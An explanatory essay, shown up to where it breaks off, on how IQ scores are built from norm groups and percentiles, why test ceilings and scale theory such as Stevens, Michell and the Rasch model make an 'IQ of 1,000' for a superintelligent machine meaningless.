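# Why IQ and similar measures lose meaning for minds far more capable than humans

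## How an IQ score is made

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a score on a set of mental tests that places one person among other people of about the same age. Psychologists developed it to compare schoolchildren with one another, and later used it to compare adults. People now apply it to machines too, but an IQ of 1,000 would not mean that a machine is ten times as intelligent as an average person. The reason lies in how psychologists turn test answers into a score.

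### Mental age and the first quotient

In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet and the psychiatrist Théodore Simon published a series of short tasks to find children who needed extra help at school. They had looked for a single sign of intelligence without finding one, so they sorted their tasks by the age at which children usually manage them. A six-year-old who passes the tasks that six-year-olds usually pass, and nothing harder, has a mental age of six.

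Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, turned the French scale into an American test, the Stanford–Binet, in 1916. Each age level up to ten had six tests, and each test was worth two months. A child who passed everything up to the six-year level, then five of the six tests for age seven, three for age eight, two for age nine and one for age ten, would earn 94 months, a mental age of seven years and ten months. Terman then calculated the ratio IQ, the older form of the score, by dividing mental age by actual age, as the German psychologist William Stern had proposed in 1912, and multiplying by 100. If the child was exactly seven, or 84 months old, 94 divided by 84 gave an IQ of 112.

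Terman also had to make the average child score 100. Under Binet's own arrangement, the average five-year-old tested at nearly six and the average twelve-year-old at about eleven. Terman tried the tasks on roughly 1,000 unselected schoolchildren, and wherever the median was not 100, he moved tests to another age level or changed the standard for a pass. He needed three rounds of these changes. The average of 100 is therefore a result of how he adjusted the test, not a finding about children.

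The ratio doesn't work for adults, because performance on these tests stops rising somewhere in the middle teens while age keeps increasing. Someone with a mental age of 16 at both 16 and 48 would see her ratio IQ fall from 100 to 33 without having lost any ability. Terman prevented this fall by treating everyone over 16 as if they were 16, so that an 18-year-old and a 60-year-old who both have a mental age of 12 both score 75. But mental ages above 16 still don't correspond to any real age, since there is no later age at which the average person performs at "mental age 19". Terman chose the month values of his hardest tests so that ordinary adults would score at the adult level, and he conceded that these values were somewhat arbitrary. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a definition of intelligence that covers machines, dismisses mental age as a discredited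 concept that never applied to adults.

The ratio formula does even worse with a machine. Suppose a two-year-old program does as well on the test as an average adult. Its mental age would be 16, so its IQ would be 16 divided by 2, times 100, or 800, even though it would have no ability that an ordinary adult lacks. Under Terman's rule for adults, an IQ of 1,000 would require a mental age of 160, but nobody has lived to 160, so there is no average performance at that age to compare with.

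### Wechsler's deviation IQ

The American psychologist David Wechsler dropped the comparison between ages and kept only the comparison between people. His first test, the Wechsler–Bellevue of 1939, popularized the deviation IQ, which nearly every test now uses. The publisher first gives the test to a large sample, the norm group, whose results determine what each score means. Everyone who takes the test afterwards gets a score that shows how far their result is above or below the group's average.

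The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread around their average. By convention the average is 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. However, the Stanford–Binet used 16 points from 1960 until its current edition, which uses 15, and Legg and Hutter report that 25 is common in Europe. A person two standard deviations above the average would therefore have an IQ of 130, 132 or 150 for the same performance, depending on the convention.

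Testers no longer calculate IQ by dividing mental age by actual age. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), a study of tests meant for both people and computer programs, calls the "Q" in IQ a historical relic. The change of method matters when comparing old and new scores. In the group on which Terman and his colleague Maud Merrill standardized their 1937 revision, about 1.3 percent had a ratio IQ of 140 or more. Only about 0.4 percent of people have a deviation IQ that high, because that is the share of a bell curve that lies that far above the average.

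The current edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the WAIS-5, appeared in 2024 and covers ages 16 to 90. Its publisher, Pearson, groups the subtests under verbal comprehension, visual-spatial ability, fluid reasoning (working out new problems), working memory and processing speed in its brochure *Measure more with WAIS-5*. Pearson's *WAIS-5 "By the numbers"* (2025) lists 20 subtests and a norm group of 2,020 people, whose results Pearson collected in 2023 and 2024.

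The overall score, called the Full Scale IQ, is based on only seven of the subtests, which take about 45 minutes. The test-taker explains how two things are alike, defines words, copies patterns with coloured blocks, finds the missing piece of a visual pattern, works out which shapes would balance a scale, puts spoken digits in order, and copies symbols within a time limit.

The fifth edition of the Stanford–Binet was published in 2003 and can be given from age two. It has one verbal and one nonverbal subtest for each of five abilities: fluid reasoning, knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual-spatial processing and working memory. Its norm group had 4,800 people. Both tests combine scores on different kinds of task into one total. The usual justification is that people who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the others, a pattern psychologists summarize as the general factor.

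### One score, step by step

Pearson's *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale-Fifth Edition Score Report* (2024) is a sample that shows psychologists what a finished result looks like. The examinee is a 70-year-old woman. On Block Design, the subtest with the coloured blocks, she earns a raw score of 31 points, three of them for speed. A raw score alone doesn't show whether she did well or poorly.

The psychologist looks up 31 in a table for the woman's own age group and finds a scaled score of 11. Scaled scores on subtests have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so 11 is slightly above average. It is at the 63rd percentile, which means that about 63 percent of her age group do no better. The specimen also compares her with people aged 20 to 34, and there the same 31 points earn a scaled score of 8, or roughly the 25th percentile. Her performance is the same in both comparisons,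 so the difference in scores comes entirely from the comparison group.

Her scaled scores on the seven subtests are 14, 15, 11, 12, 10, 9 and 11, which add up to 82. Seven average scores would add up to 70. The sum is again compared with the norm group, and 82 is at the 77th percentile, which corresponds to a Full Scale IQ of 111 in the specimen. The specimen also includes a 95 percent confidence interval of 106 to 116, because no single sitting measures a person exactly.

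The last step, from percentile to IQ, takes a little arithmetic. The publisher assumes that results follow the bell-shaped normal curve and finds the point on that curve below which the given share of people lies. The distance of that point from the average, counted in standard deviations, is the z-score. Then

IQ = 100 + 15 × z.

For someone at the 98th percentile, the point with 98 percent of the curve below it is about 2.05 standard deviations above the average. Fifteen times 2.05 is 30.75, and the IQ is 131 after rounding. Other ranks convert in the same way:

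| Percentile in the norm group | z-score | IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | −2.05 | 69 |
| 16th | −0.99 | 85 |
| 50th | 0 | 100 |
| 77th | 0.74 | 111 |
| 98th | 2.05 | 131 |
| 99.9th | 3.09 | 146 |

IQ scores form a bell curve because the conversion from raw scores is designed to produce one, whatever the distribution of the raw scores. That distribution can take many shapes, depending on how many easy and hard items the test has.

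### A rank in another form

Reversing the steps converts an IQ of 131 back to the z-score of 2.05 and then to the 98th percentile. Nobody can recover from the IQ alone which problems the person solved, how hard they were or how long they took. The score expresses the person's rank in the norm group in another form and does not measure an amount of thinking.

IQs from different norm groups therefore can't be used to compare performances. The sample child in a *WISC-V Score Report* (2013), from the Wechsler test for children, has a Full Scale IQ of 97, at the 42nd percentile. The 70-year-old has an IQ of 111. The 14-point difference means only that she ranks higher among people her age than the child does among children, not that she can solve more problems or harder ones.

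The average IQ also cannot rise for long, because test publishers keep drawing new norm groups and setting each one's average to 100. Over much of the twentieth century, people in many countries got better at the tests, by about three IQ points a decade on fixed norms, but the average IQ stayed near 100. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), which examines what would follow from defining an AI agent's intelligence as its IQ score, notes that test developers have to keep adjusting the difficulty of items or recalculating the average and the spread. An IQ score describes a person relative to others, as the word "tall" does. If everyone else grew by ten centimetres, a man of 1.90 metres would no longer be tall, though his height would be the same.

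An IQ of 1,000 would be 900 points above the average. Dividing by 15 gives a z-score of 60, but no earlier step in the scoring could have produced that z-score. A machine that takes the WAIS-5 can at most do better than all 2,020 people in the norm group. It will probably also run out of items, since every test has a ceiling, the highest score it can give. "Sixty standard deviations above the average person" looks like a rank, but it has no content because no one in the norm group scored anywhere near it.

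A norm group for machines would be hard to define because, as *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* points out, nobody knows which machines to average over. The same chatbot would score as a genius in a sample of pocket calculators but might score below average among this year's best chatbots. Legg and Hutter point out that some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that new technology would keep shifting the distribution. They conclude that machines need an absolute measure, one that doesn't depend on what else took the test.

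### Superintelligence and the three kinds of scale

The minds people describe as having an IQ of 1,000 are usually called superintelligences. In his 2014 book on the subject, the philosopher Nick Bostrom tentatively defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *AI as IA* (2025) quotes this definition and remarks that writers typically explain superintelligence by starting from general human intelligence and adding more of the same. The picture of a very high IQ fits that habit well, but Bostrom's definition doesn't require that picture. It compares a mind with humans, as an IQ does, but it includes no number or unit and doesn't specify how the mind works.

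The phrase "virtually all domains" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also excludes computing systems that greatly exceed humans in only one or a few domains. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calls such systems "savants" and includes both a pocket calculator and a program that predicts how proteins fold. In its hypothetical illustration with 20 domains, the superintelligence beats humans in 17 and the savant in two. A single IQ total could hide this difference, because a savant whose few domains were those tested by the seven Wechsler subtests would get the highest score available and still fall far short of Bostrom's definition.

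Whether a number can express "greatly exceeds" depends on its scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning, as with places in a race, where the winner may finish a second or an hour ahead of the runner-up. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning. In degrees Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. On a ratio scale, multiples also have meaning, so six kilograms is twice as heavy as three.

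Calling a machine "ten times as intelligent as the average person" requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Ratio IQ is not such a scale, despite its name, because a mental age of 12 does not represent twice the intelligence of a mental age of six. Deviation IQ has no true zero either, so the multiple depends on how the scores are numbered. The imaginary machine is 60 standard deviations above the average. With an average of 100 and 15 points to the standard deviation, it scores 1,000, or ten times the average. With the 25 points that Legg and Hutter mention, it scores 1,600, or sixteen times the average. On the scale of the Wechsler subtests, which has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, it scores 190, or nineteen times the average.

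The scores keep the same order in all three numberings, and a gap twice as large as another stays twice as large. But that ratio describes only the scores. Psychologists still dispute whether equal gaps in IQ represent equal differences in ability, for example whether the difference in ability between 100 and 115 is the same as between 115 and 130.

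## What IQ scores mean near and beyond the human maximum

An IQ score is a rank, so it depends on comparison with other people, and there are few people to compare with near the top of the scale. The standard tests stop at an IQ of 160, their norm groups contain hardly anyone above 150, and an IQ of about 195 would rank someone first among everyone alive.

### Where the tests stop

The maximum score on each subtest limits how high an IQ score can go. The *Stanford-Binet Intelligence Scales* product page from HMH, the test's former publisher, gives a range of 1 to 19 for each subtest, and the Wechsler subtests also stop at 19. A score of 19 is three standard deviations above the average, which about one person in 740 reaches. Someone who barely earns a 19 gets the same score as someone who could have solved much harder problems.

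A person who scores 19 on every subtest gets a total IQ above 145, more than three standard deviations above the average, because such a person is much rarer than someone who scores 19 on one subtest. But the total has a ceiling too. HMH gives 160 as the highest ordinary Full Scale IQ on the fifth edition of the Stanford–Binet, and the score chart in Pearson's *WAIS-5 Score Report with Demographically Referenced Scores* (2026) also ends at 160. That is four standard deviations above the average, and about one person in 32,000 scores that high.

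Neither publisher tested anything like 32,000 people. The WAIS-5 sample had 2,020. On a normal curve, one person in 2,020 has an IQ above 149. The best scorer in a random group of that size averages about 152, or 3.44 standard deviations above the mean, because the best scorer is sometimes far above 149. Doubling the sample raises this average by only about three points.

| Test | People in the norm group | Expected IQ of the best scorer | Highest ordinary IQ |
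|---|---|---|---|
| WAIS-5 (adults) | 2,020 | 152 | 160 |
| WISC-V (children) | 2,200 | 152 | 160 |
| Stanford–Binet, fifth edition | 4,800 | 155 | 160 |

Even these figures are generous, since psychologists compare each test-taker only with people of a similar age. The WISC-V covers ages 6 to 16, so its sample of 2,200 children has about 200 for each year of age, and the highest scorer among 200 would on average have an IQ of about 141. Publishers can smooth the results across neighbouring ages, but this doesn't add very able children to the sample.

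The actual counts are about as low as expected from the arithmetic. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019), a technical report on the WISC-V, reports that only 16 of the 2,200 children scored 150 or more on any composite, which is a total over several subtests. Sixteen is a small number given that each child had several composite scores, and so several chances to reach 150. The publisher set the top few points below the ceiling mostly by extending a curve beyond the highest-scoring child it tested.

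### How rare each score would be

The normal curve assigns a rarity to any IQ, however high. For a score z standard deviations above the average, where z is large, the share of people who exceed it is close to

e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)).

Each further 15 points makes a score rarer by a larger factor than the previous 15 did, because z is squared in the exponent. A score of 145 is about 17 times as rare as 130, and a score of 210 is more than a thousand times as rare as 195.

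| IQ | Standard deviations above average | One person in |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 32,000 |
| 180 | 5.33 | 21 million |
| 195 | 6.33 | 8.3 billion |
| 210 | 7.33 | 9 trillion |
| 225 | 8.33 | 25 quadrillion (2.5 × 10^16) |
| 300 | 13.33 | 10^40 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 10^784 |

A little over eight billion people are alive, and the curve predicts that roughly one of them has an IQ of 195 or higher. Demographers estimate that somewhat more than 100 billion people have ever been born, and the highest IQ among all of them would be only about 201.

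Above that, "rarer than one in N people" refers to people who do not exist. If every atom in the observable universe, roughly 10^80 of them, were a person taking the test, the highest IQ would be about 385. An IQ of 1,000 would need a population more than 10^700 times larger.

### The far end of the curve is an assumption

The table assumes that IQ scores follow a normal curve even far from the average. There is good reason to think they do near the middle. Redvaldsen (2020), in *Do the Mega and Titan Tests Yield Accurate Results?*, a study of two puzzle tests for very able adults, cites a review of ten surveys whose results fit a normal distribution. But a survey can only test the curve in the range where it has enough people, and a sample of a few thousand contains almost nobody above 155.

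A small departure from the curve could go unnoticed in a norm group and still greatly change the number of people with extremely high scores. Suppose one person in a thousand belonged to a subgroup with the usual average of 100 but twice the usual spread. A norm group of 2,020 would include about two of them. The share of people scoring above 130 would barely move, from 2.28 to 2.29 percent. But about one person in 1.3 million would score above 195, or some 6,400 living people instead of one. Nobody has shown that such a subgroup exists, but norm groups of this size are too small to rule it out.

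IQ scores would fit the normal curve by definition if psychologists assigned them by rank alone. An IQ of 195 would then mean first place among 8.3 billion people, and finding that person would require testing everyone with problems hard enough to separate the best from the second best. In practice, test publishers extrapolate very high scores. They see how many extra raw points go with each step in IQ in the range where they have test-takers, then continue those steps upward. The number of people who would reach a score made this way can't be calculated from the normal curve and has to be measured.

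### Extended norms for gifted children

Some psychologists need to tell very able children apart, for example to decide whether a child should skip several school years. The US National Association for Gifted Children therefore asked Pearson for a second set of WISC-V scoring tables, which Pearson made. These tables raise the maximum subtest score from 19 to 28 and allow composite scores up to 210.

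The tables are based on the original 2,200 children and on 108 highly gifted children aged 6 to 16. Psychologists from the association supplied the gifted children's results. Raiford and colleagues give the case of a nine-year-old with 46 raw points on Similarities, the subtest that asks how two things are alike. That raw score converts to 19 in the ordinary table and 26 in the extended one. With the same answers, the child's verbal composite rises from 155 to 180 and the Full Scale IQ from 146 to 154.

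The extended tables seem to work for separating children. About 43 percent of the gifted group got a higher Full Scale IQ from them, and the highest score rose from 156 to 162. If two children tie at 19 but one solved several harder problems, the extended score reflects that difference. The group's average rose only from 134.9 to 136.3.

The rarities assigned to these scores are much less secure. A subtest score of 28 is six standard deviations above the average, or one child in a billion. Fewer than 150 million children of any single age are alive, so no child can be that rare among children the same age. Raiford and colleagues expect a Full Scale IQ of 180 or more in only one child out of 20 million, but their sample had only 2,308 children. The extended scale also has a ceiling. Among the youngest six-year-olds, raw scores of 26 and 32 on Matrix Reasoning, a test of visual patterns, both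 earn a 28.

Very high scores are usually due partly to luck in the form of measurement error, so psychologists estimate a person's true level as somewhat closer to the average than the score. On the Cognitive Proficiency Index, the composite for working memory and processing speed, a score of 210 has a 90 percent confidence interval of 196 to 208, which doesn't include the score itself. About one person in 13 billion would be expected to reach the bottom of that interval, and about one in 3 trillion the top.

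### The Stanford–Binet above 160

The fifth edition of the Stanford–Binet has an Extended IQ scale that runs from 161 to 225, and PRO-ED's *SB5 Interpretive Manual*, from the current publisher, still includes the procedure for calculating it. If scores followed a normal curve, one person in 25 quadrillion would score 225, but the test's norms are based on 4,800 people.

*Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities* (Ruf, 2003), a bulletin from the test's publisher at the time, describes the Extended IQ as experimental and advises psychologists not to expect many scores above 160. Ruf puts the number of Americans above that level at about 933. This looks too low by a factor of ten, since the normal curve gives about 9,000 in a population of 290 million. Even if there were 9,000, most psychologists would never test one of them.

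Ruf's bulletin is more useful for its evidence about older scores. An earlier edition of the test, Form L-M, kept a lightly adjusted version of the ratio IQ, and specialists in gifted children used it into the 1990s because it gave a wide range of high scores. The norm group for the fifth edition happened to include a few people who had scored above 200 on Form L-M, but none of them scored above 148 on the new test.

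Part of the gap comes from using ratio IQs. A six-year-old who performs like an average twelve-year-old has a ratio IQ of 200, but the calculation doesn't measure how rare such children are. Specialists who used Form L-M found far more children with very high scores than the normal curve predicts. Ruf concludes that the scores reflected real differences in ability but could not be converted to percentiles.

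The children's ranking also changes between the tests. Ruf lists 23 children and young adults already identified as gifted. One boy scored 203 on Form L-M and 144 on the fifth edition, while another scored 138 and 142, so the gap between them shrank from 65 points to two. A third boy scored 181 on Form L-M but only 126 on the fifth edition, 16 points below the boy who had scored 138 on the older test. Form L-M relied heavily on vocabulary and reasoning, while the fifth edition also gives weight to working memory and visual tasks, so the ranking depends partly on what the test includes.

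### Record IQs and the end of the Guinness category

Most of the famous IQs above 200 also date from childhood. The American columnist Marilyn vos Savant is supposed to have an IQ of 228. According to Riot IQ, the website of a company that sells an intelligence test, this is a ratio IQ from 1956, when she was ten and a Stanford–Binet test gave her a mental age of 22 years and 11 months. Like any mental age above 16, that figure doesn't correspond to a real age, and only means that at ten she passed tests that most adults fail. Dolan (2026), in *What is the highest IQ ever recorded?*, reports that specialists in mental measurement are sceptical of her figure and of the 230 attributed to the mathematician Terence Tao.

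Guinness listed vos Savant as the person with the highest IQ from 1986 to 1989. Mental Floss' *What Is the Highest IQ Ever Recorded?* reports that she qualified with the Stanford–Binet and the Mega Test, and that Guinness ended the category in 1990 because it considered IQ tests too unreliable to identify a single record holder. BBC Science Focus' *This is the highest IQ recorded in the world in 2026* gives the same reason. It also mentions an IQ record that Guinness awarded in February 2026 to 61,980 people in Riyadh who signed up for a test within a month. Guinness can check the number of sign-ups more directly than it can check an IQ of 228.

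### The Mega Test

The Mega Test was a serious attempt to build an adult test with a much higher ceiling. Ronald Hoeflin, an American philosopher and amateur test designer, published it in the science magazine *Omni* in April 1985 and claimed it could pick out one person in a million. It has 48 problems, half of them verbal analogies and half spatial or numerical. Test-takers worked at home without supervision and could use reference books and a pocket calculator. The instructions suggested spending no more than a month on it.

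Redvaldsen counts 3,258 readers who sent in answers. They averaged 15 correct out of 48, and the best got 45. To convert these raw scores into IQs, Hoeflin had only the readers' own reports of their earlier scores on other tests. He had no random sample, and one of any practical size would have been useless because it wouldn't have contained anyone at the level he wanted to measure.

Redvaldsen later redid the conversion on a scale with a standard deviation of 16 points. He estimated from the readers' reported scores on three established tests that 15 correct answers correspond to an IQ of 137. He then ranked the 1,566 readers with 15 or more correct and matched their ranks to the part of the normal curve above 137. This put the reader with 45 correct at about 170 and showed Hoeflin's official scores to be too high, by ten points at 30 correct answers and eleven at 40.

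But this calculation treats the 1,566 readers as all the people above 137 in a random crowd of well over 100,000, when they were people who liked puzzles, read *Omni* and had the time. An IQ of 170 on this scale means a rank of about one in 160,000, but that rank follows from the assumption about the crowd, since nobody compared the best reader with 160,000 other people. The scale is also very sensitive at the top, where going from 42 correct answers to 45 multiplies the supposed rarity by about seven.

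Redvaldsen still concludes that the Mega Test probably reaches the one-in-a-million level, at 46, 47 or 48 correct answers. No reader got that many, so this too is extrapolation. The evidence for Hoeflin's second test, the Titan Test of 1990, is even weaker, because only 391 readers took it and Redvaldsen had to convert their results using the Mega Test. He puts its limit at about the one-in-100,000 level.

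It's also unclear how far the Mega Test measures the same thing as an ordinary IQ test. Redvaldsen gives its correlation as 0.137 with the Wechsler adult test, 0.374 with the Stanford–Binet, and about 0.56 with two other tests, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Correlations shrink in a group where nearly everyone scores high, so the two lowest figures exaggerate the mismatch. Still, a month of library work on the Mega Test rewards persistence and an interest in puzzles, which a 45-minute test with an examiner in the room mostly doesn't.

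### Differences within the top 1 percent

There is still good evidence that differences among very able people matter. Much of it comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971 and also looked at verbal ability. Its researchers avoided the usual ceiling by giving children of about 12 or 13 the SAT, the American college admission test for students finishing high school. Children who all get nearly everything right on a test for their own age get widely different scores on the SAT.

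In 2005 the psychologists Jonathan Wai, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,975 people whose test scores at about age 13 had put them in the top 1 percent. They compared the group's top and bottom quarters some twenty years later. Differences in the early scores predicted who would earn a doctorate, hold a patent, have a high income or get tenure at a leading American university. The two quarters should have done about equally well if ability stopped mattering above some threshold.

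A 2001 study by Lubinski, Benbow and two colleagues followed 320 people with even higher scores. Before turning 13, they had scored at least 700 out of 800 on the math part of the SAT or at least 630 out of 800 on the verbal part. The researchers put this group in the top one in 10,000. Ten years later, its members were pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate.

One in 10,000 corresponds to an IQ of about 156 on the normal curve, the highest rarity for which the study has a sizeable group. The rarity is an estimate, because the participants came from talent searches rather than a random sample, and the SAT is not a full IQ test. Even so, the findings support using scores in this range to rank very able people, at least roughly, up to about the level where the standard tests stop.

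The method that made this possible requires an older group whose test can be borrowed. A 12-year-old can take a test for 17-year-olds because its makers can try out the questions on plenty of 17-year-olds. There is no older or more able group of people whose test the most able adults could take, and there would be none for a mind far more capable than any human.

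## Whether IQ points are equal steps

Even a test without a ceiling would not show how much ability one IQ point represents. Anyone who reads an IQ of 1,000 as 900 points of extra ability assumes that points near 1,000 are as large as points near 100. Psychologists disagree about whether points are the same size even between 100 and 130.

### Which rescalings a scale allows

The usual vocabulary for this question comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), by the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A 19-member committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether sensations such as loudness can be measured, without reaching agreement. Stevens thought the members were really disagreeing about what "measurement" means. He proposed sorting scales by how freely one can change their numbers without losing information.

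The hardness scale for minerals ranks them by which ones scratch which, with talc at 1, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. Changing diamond's number to 500 would still correctly show that it scratches all the others. Temperature scales can be changed in fewer ways, because equal steps must stay equal. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, meets this requirement. Units of length can be converted only by multiplying, as with feet to inches, because zero length is zero in any unit.

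| Scale | Example | Permitted rescaling | A statement that survives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Anything that keeps the order | Diamond is harder than corundum |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiply by a positive number, then add any number | The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30 |
| Ratio | Length | Multiply by a positive number | One rope is twice as long as another |

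A statement about scores is therefore meaningful only if it stays true under every permitted rescaling. Stevens applied this idea to statistics. As *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains, he wanted researchers to use only statistics that don't depend on which legitimate set of numbers they choose.

"Twice as intelligent" fails the test even if IQ is an interval scale, because the multiple changes with the numbering of the scores.

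The claim that a machine is "as far above us as we are above a mouse" compares two differences, so it doesn't require a true zero. It would be meaningful on an interval scale but not on an ordinal one, even if mice, people and machines can all be ranked in a single order. If the mouse scores 1, the human 2 and the machine 3, the two gaps are equal. Scores of 1, 2 and 50 keep the same order but put the machine far beyond us, while scores of 1, 49 and 50 put it barely ahead.

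Stevens was unsure whether IQ is an ordinal or an interval scale. In 1946 he described intelligence tests as "ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales". A table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, based on his 1959 work, lists raw scores as ordinal and standard scores, which include deviation IQ, as interval with a question mark. He also pointed out that averages and standard deviations, the two statistics that define a deviation IQ, strictly should not be used with ordinal scales, although he thought psychologists often got useful results from them anyway.

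### Michell's objection

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell thinks his colleagues assumed, without checking, that the attributes they measure are quantities. Length is a quantity, so a number can express the ratio of any two lengths, as Michell (1997) explains with the length of a page. This works because lengths add up. A three-metre rod, for example, is as long as a one-metre rod and a two-metre rod laid end to end. Being able to put things in order doesn't show that they add up in this way.

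Michell's *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000) argues that psychologists never seriously tested whether mental abilities are quantities, and then ignored the omission. He calls this "pathological science". His *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008) puts part of the blame on Stevens, who defined measurement as assigning numbers by any rule. It also blames psychologists' wish to look like physicists, and the research money that doing so brought.

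Michell doesn't claim that a test of quantity is impossible, but he wants a psychological theory that explains what would make one problem require exactly twice as much ability as another. Theories of child development such as Jean Piaget's explain why one task is harder than another, but no theory explains how many times harder. Binet might have agreed, since according to Michell's *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (2012), he said that his own scale didn't measure intelligence and only classified people within a hierarchy of intellectual qualities.

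Michell later made the stronger claim that abilities probably aren't quantities at all. Going from easy to moderately hard mathematics takes different knowledge and strategies than going from moderately hard to very hard mathematics. He argues that these two steps differ in kind, so neither is larger and they aren't equal.

The philosopher Cristian Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, doesn't think this settles the matter. The argument depends on treating mathematical ability as only a collection of skills. If that were right, we couldn't rank two students who can each solve problems the other can't, so ability wouldn't even be ordinal. Psychologists can instead treat ability as something that explains the skills. People could at first only rank temperatures, too, and scientists took centuries to turn temperature into a quantity. Larroulet Philippi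 thinks it is up to psychologists to show that they can do the same for ability, and he doesn't predict that they will.

### The Rasch model

The main reply to Michell comes from item response theory, a family of models that relate a person's chance of solving an item to the person's ability and the item's properties. The simplest is the model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

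P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. A person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it.

Suppose Ana has an ability of 1 and Ben an ability of 2. An easy item has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 2. For Ben on the easy item, ability minus difficulty is 2 and exp(−2) is 0.135, so his chance of success is 1 divided by 1.135, or 88 percent. The table also gives the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

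| | Easy item (difficulty 0) | Hard item (difficulty 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (ability 1) | 73%, odds 2.72 | 27%, odds 0.37 |
| Ben (ability 2) | 88%, odds 7.39 | 50%, odds 1.00 |

Ben is ahead of Ana by 15 percentage points on the easy item and by 23 on the hard one, but his odds of answering correctly are 2.72 times hers on both, as they would be on any other item that fits the model. Someone with an ability of 3 would have 2.72 times Ben's odds. So equal steps in ability multiply the odds by equal factors, which means they add equal amounts to the logarithm of the odds.

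If Rasch ability follows a normal curve within an age group, IQ points are equal steps on the Rasch scale. The conversion from rank to IQ then doesn't distort ability, and a 15-point difference always means the same change in the log-odds of answering a given question correctly. If ability has some other distribution, the conversion stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others.

Even an IQ of 1,000 would then mean something. Suppose one standard deviation equals one unit of Rasch ability. A machine with that IQ would be 60 units above the average person. If the average person solves an item half the time, the machine would fail it about once in 10^26 attempts. Nobody could observe a failure rate that low, so testers would need items about 60 units harder. The average person would solve those only about once in 10^26 attempts, so testers couldn't measure their difficulty by trying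 them on people. If the machine solved every item, the Rasch model would give no finite best estimate of its ability.

### Whether log-odds are the right unit

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, argue that Michell's charge mostly misses item response theory. Researchers regularly check the theory's models against people's answers and reject the ones that don't fit. They can't separately test the assumption that the trait is quantitative, since a poor fit might also come from a badly worded item or the wrong curve. But Borsboom and Mellenbergh point out that scientists can hardly ever test a hypothesis in isolation.

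They also note that the Rasch model is a probabilistic version of additive conjoint measurement, the method Michell himself recommends for testing whether an attribute is a quantity. This method checks whether ability and difficulty combine like amounts that add up. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each answer an easy, a medium and a hard item. Cleo does at least as well on the medium item as Ben does on the easy one, and Ben does at least as well on the hard item as Ana does on the medium one. If ability and difficulty add up, Cleo must do at least as well on the hard item as Ana does on the easy one. This could turn out false if ability and difficulty had only an order.

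Michell replied in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004) that he was accusing psychometricians, not their models. In 2008 he added that test makers throw out items that don't fit the model, so a good fit is weak evidence.

He also describes a paradox. Removing error makes measurements more precise in other sciences, but in the Rasch model it would leave only a ranking. If testers could remove every distraction and all luck, Ana would solve every item up to her level and fail every item above it. The model's distances come from how often people miss items they could have solved, so without those errors there would be no distances to calculate. The paradox is a serious problem for the model if the errors come from the testing conditions, but less serious if chance is part of how people solve problems.

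The unit itself is also a choice. Michell shows this by replacing each ability with e raised to that ability, and doing the same with the difficulties. Ana now has 2.72, Ben 7.39 and Cleo 20.09. The formula becomes

P(correct) = (ability / difficulty) / (1 + ability / difficulty)

and gives every person the same chance on every item as before. But the gap between Ana and Ben is now 4.7 and the gap between Ben and Cleo 12.7. Ben also appears to be 2.72 times as able as Ana. If someone squared all the new numbers and adjusted the formula to match, he would be 7.39 times as able. No set of test answers could show which version is right, because all of them predict the same answers.

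Some defenders accept this. Michell quotes the psychologist Susan Embretson, who wrote that, for such traits, "there is no natural metric". She prefers the log-odds version because a given interval on it always has the same meaning for the chance of solving an item. That is a good practical reason, and it makes "one unit more able" a definite claim about test performance, though not about an amount of intelligence. Other defenders hope to do better. *Causal Rasch models* accepts Michell's account of what measurement requires and compares a reading test with a medical thermometer.

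Ordinary IQ scores are harder to defend than the Rasch model. Borsboom and Mellenbergh agree with Michell that psychologists often add up item scores and call the total a measurement without giving the justification this needs. Wechsler IQ scores come from adding up the points within each subtest and then adding up the subtest scores.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh also mention a case that doesn't fit the Rasch model, in which one item is harder than another for very intelligent people but easier for less intelligent people. This could happen if the first item leads some of the more intelligent people to think of a more complicated answer than the tester had in mind. They may still do better than others on both items, but the Rasch model requires the same order of difficulty for everyone. Such reversals could be more common with a mind far more capable than the people who wrote the test.

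### Milliseconds and digits

Some people who discuss superintelligence suggest avoiding the problem by using subtests with physical units. Testers can measure reaction time in milliseconds and count how many digits someone can repeat backwards. Both are related to IQ, so one could work out what an IQ of 1,000 predicts for each.

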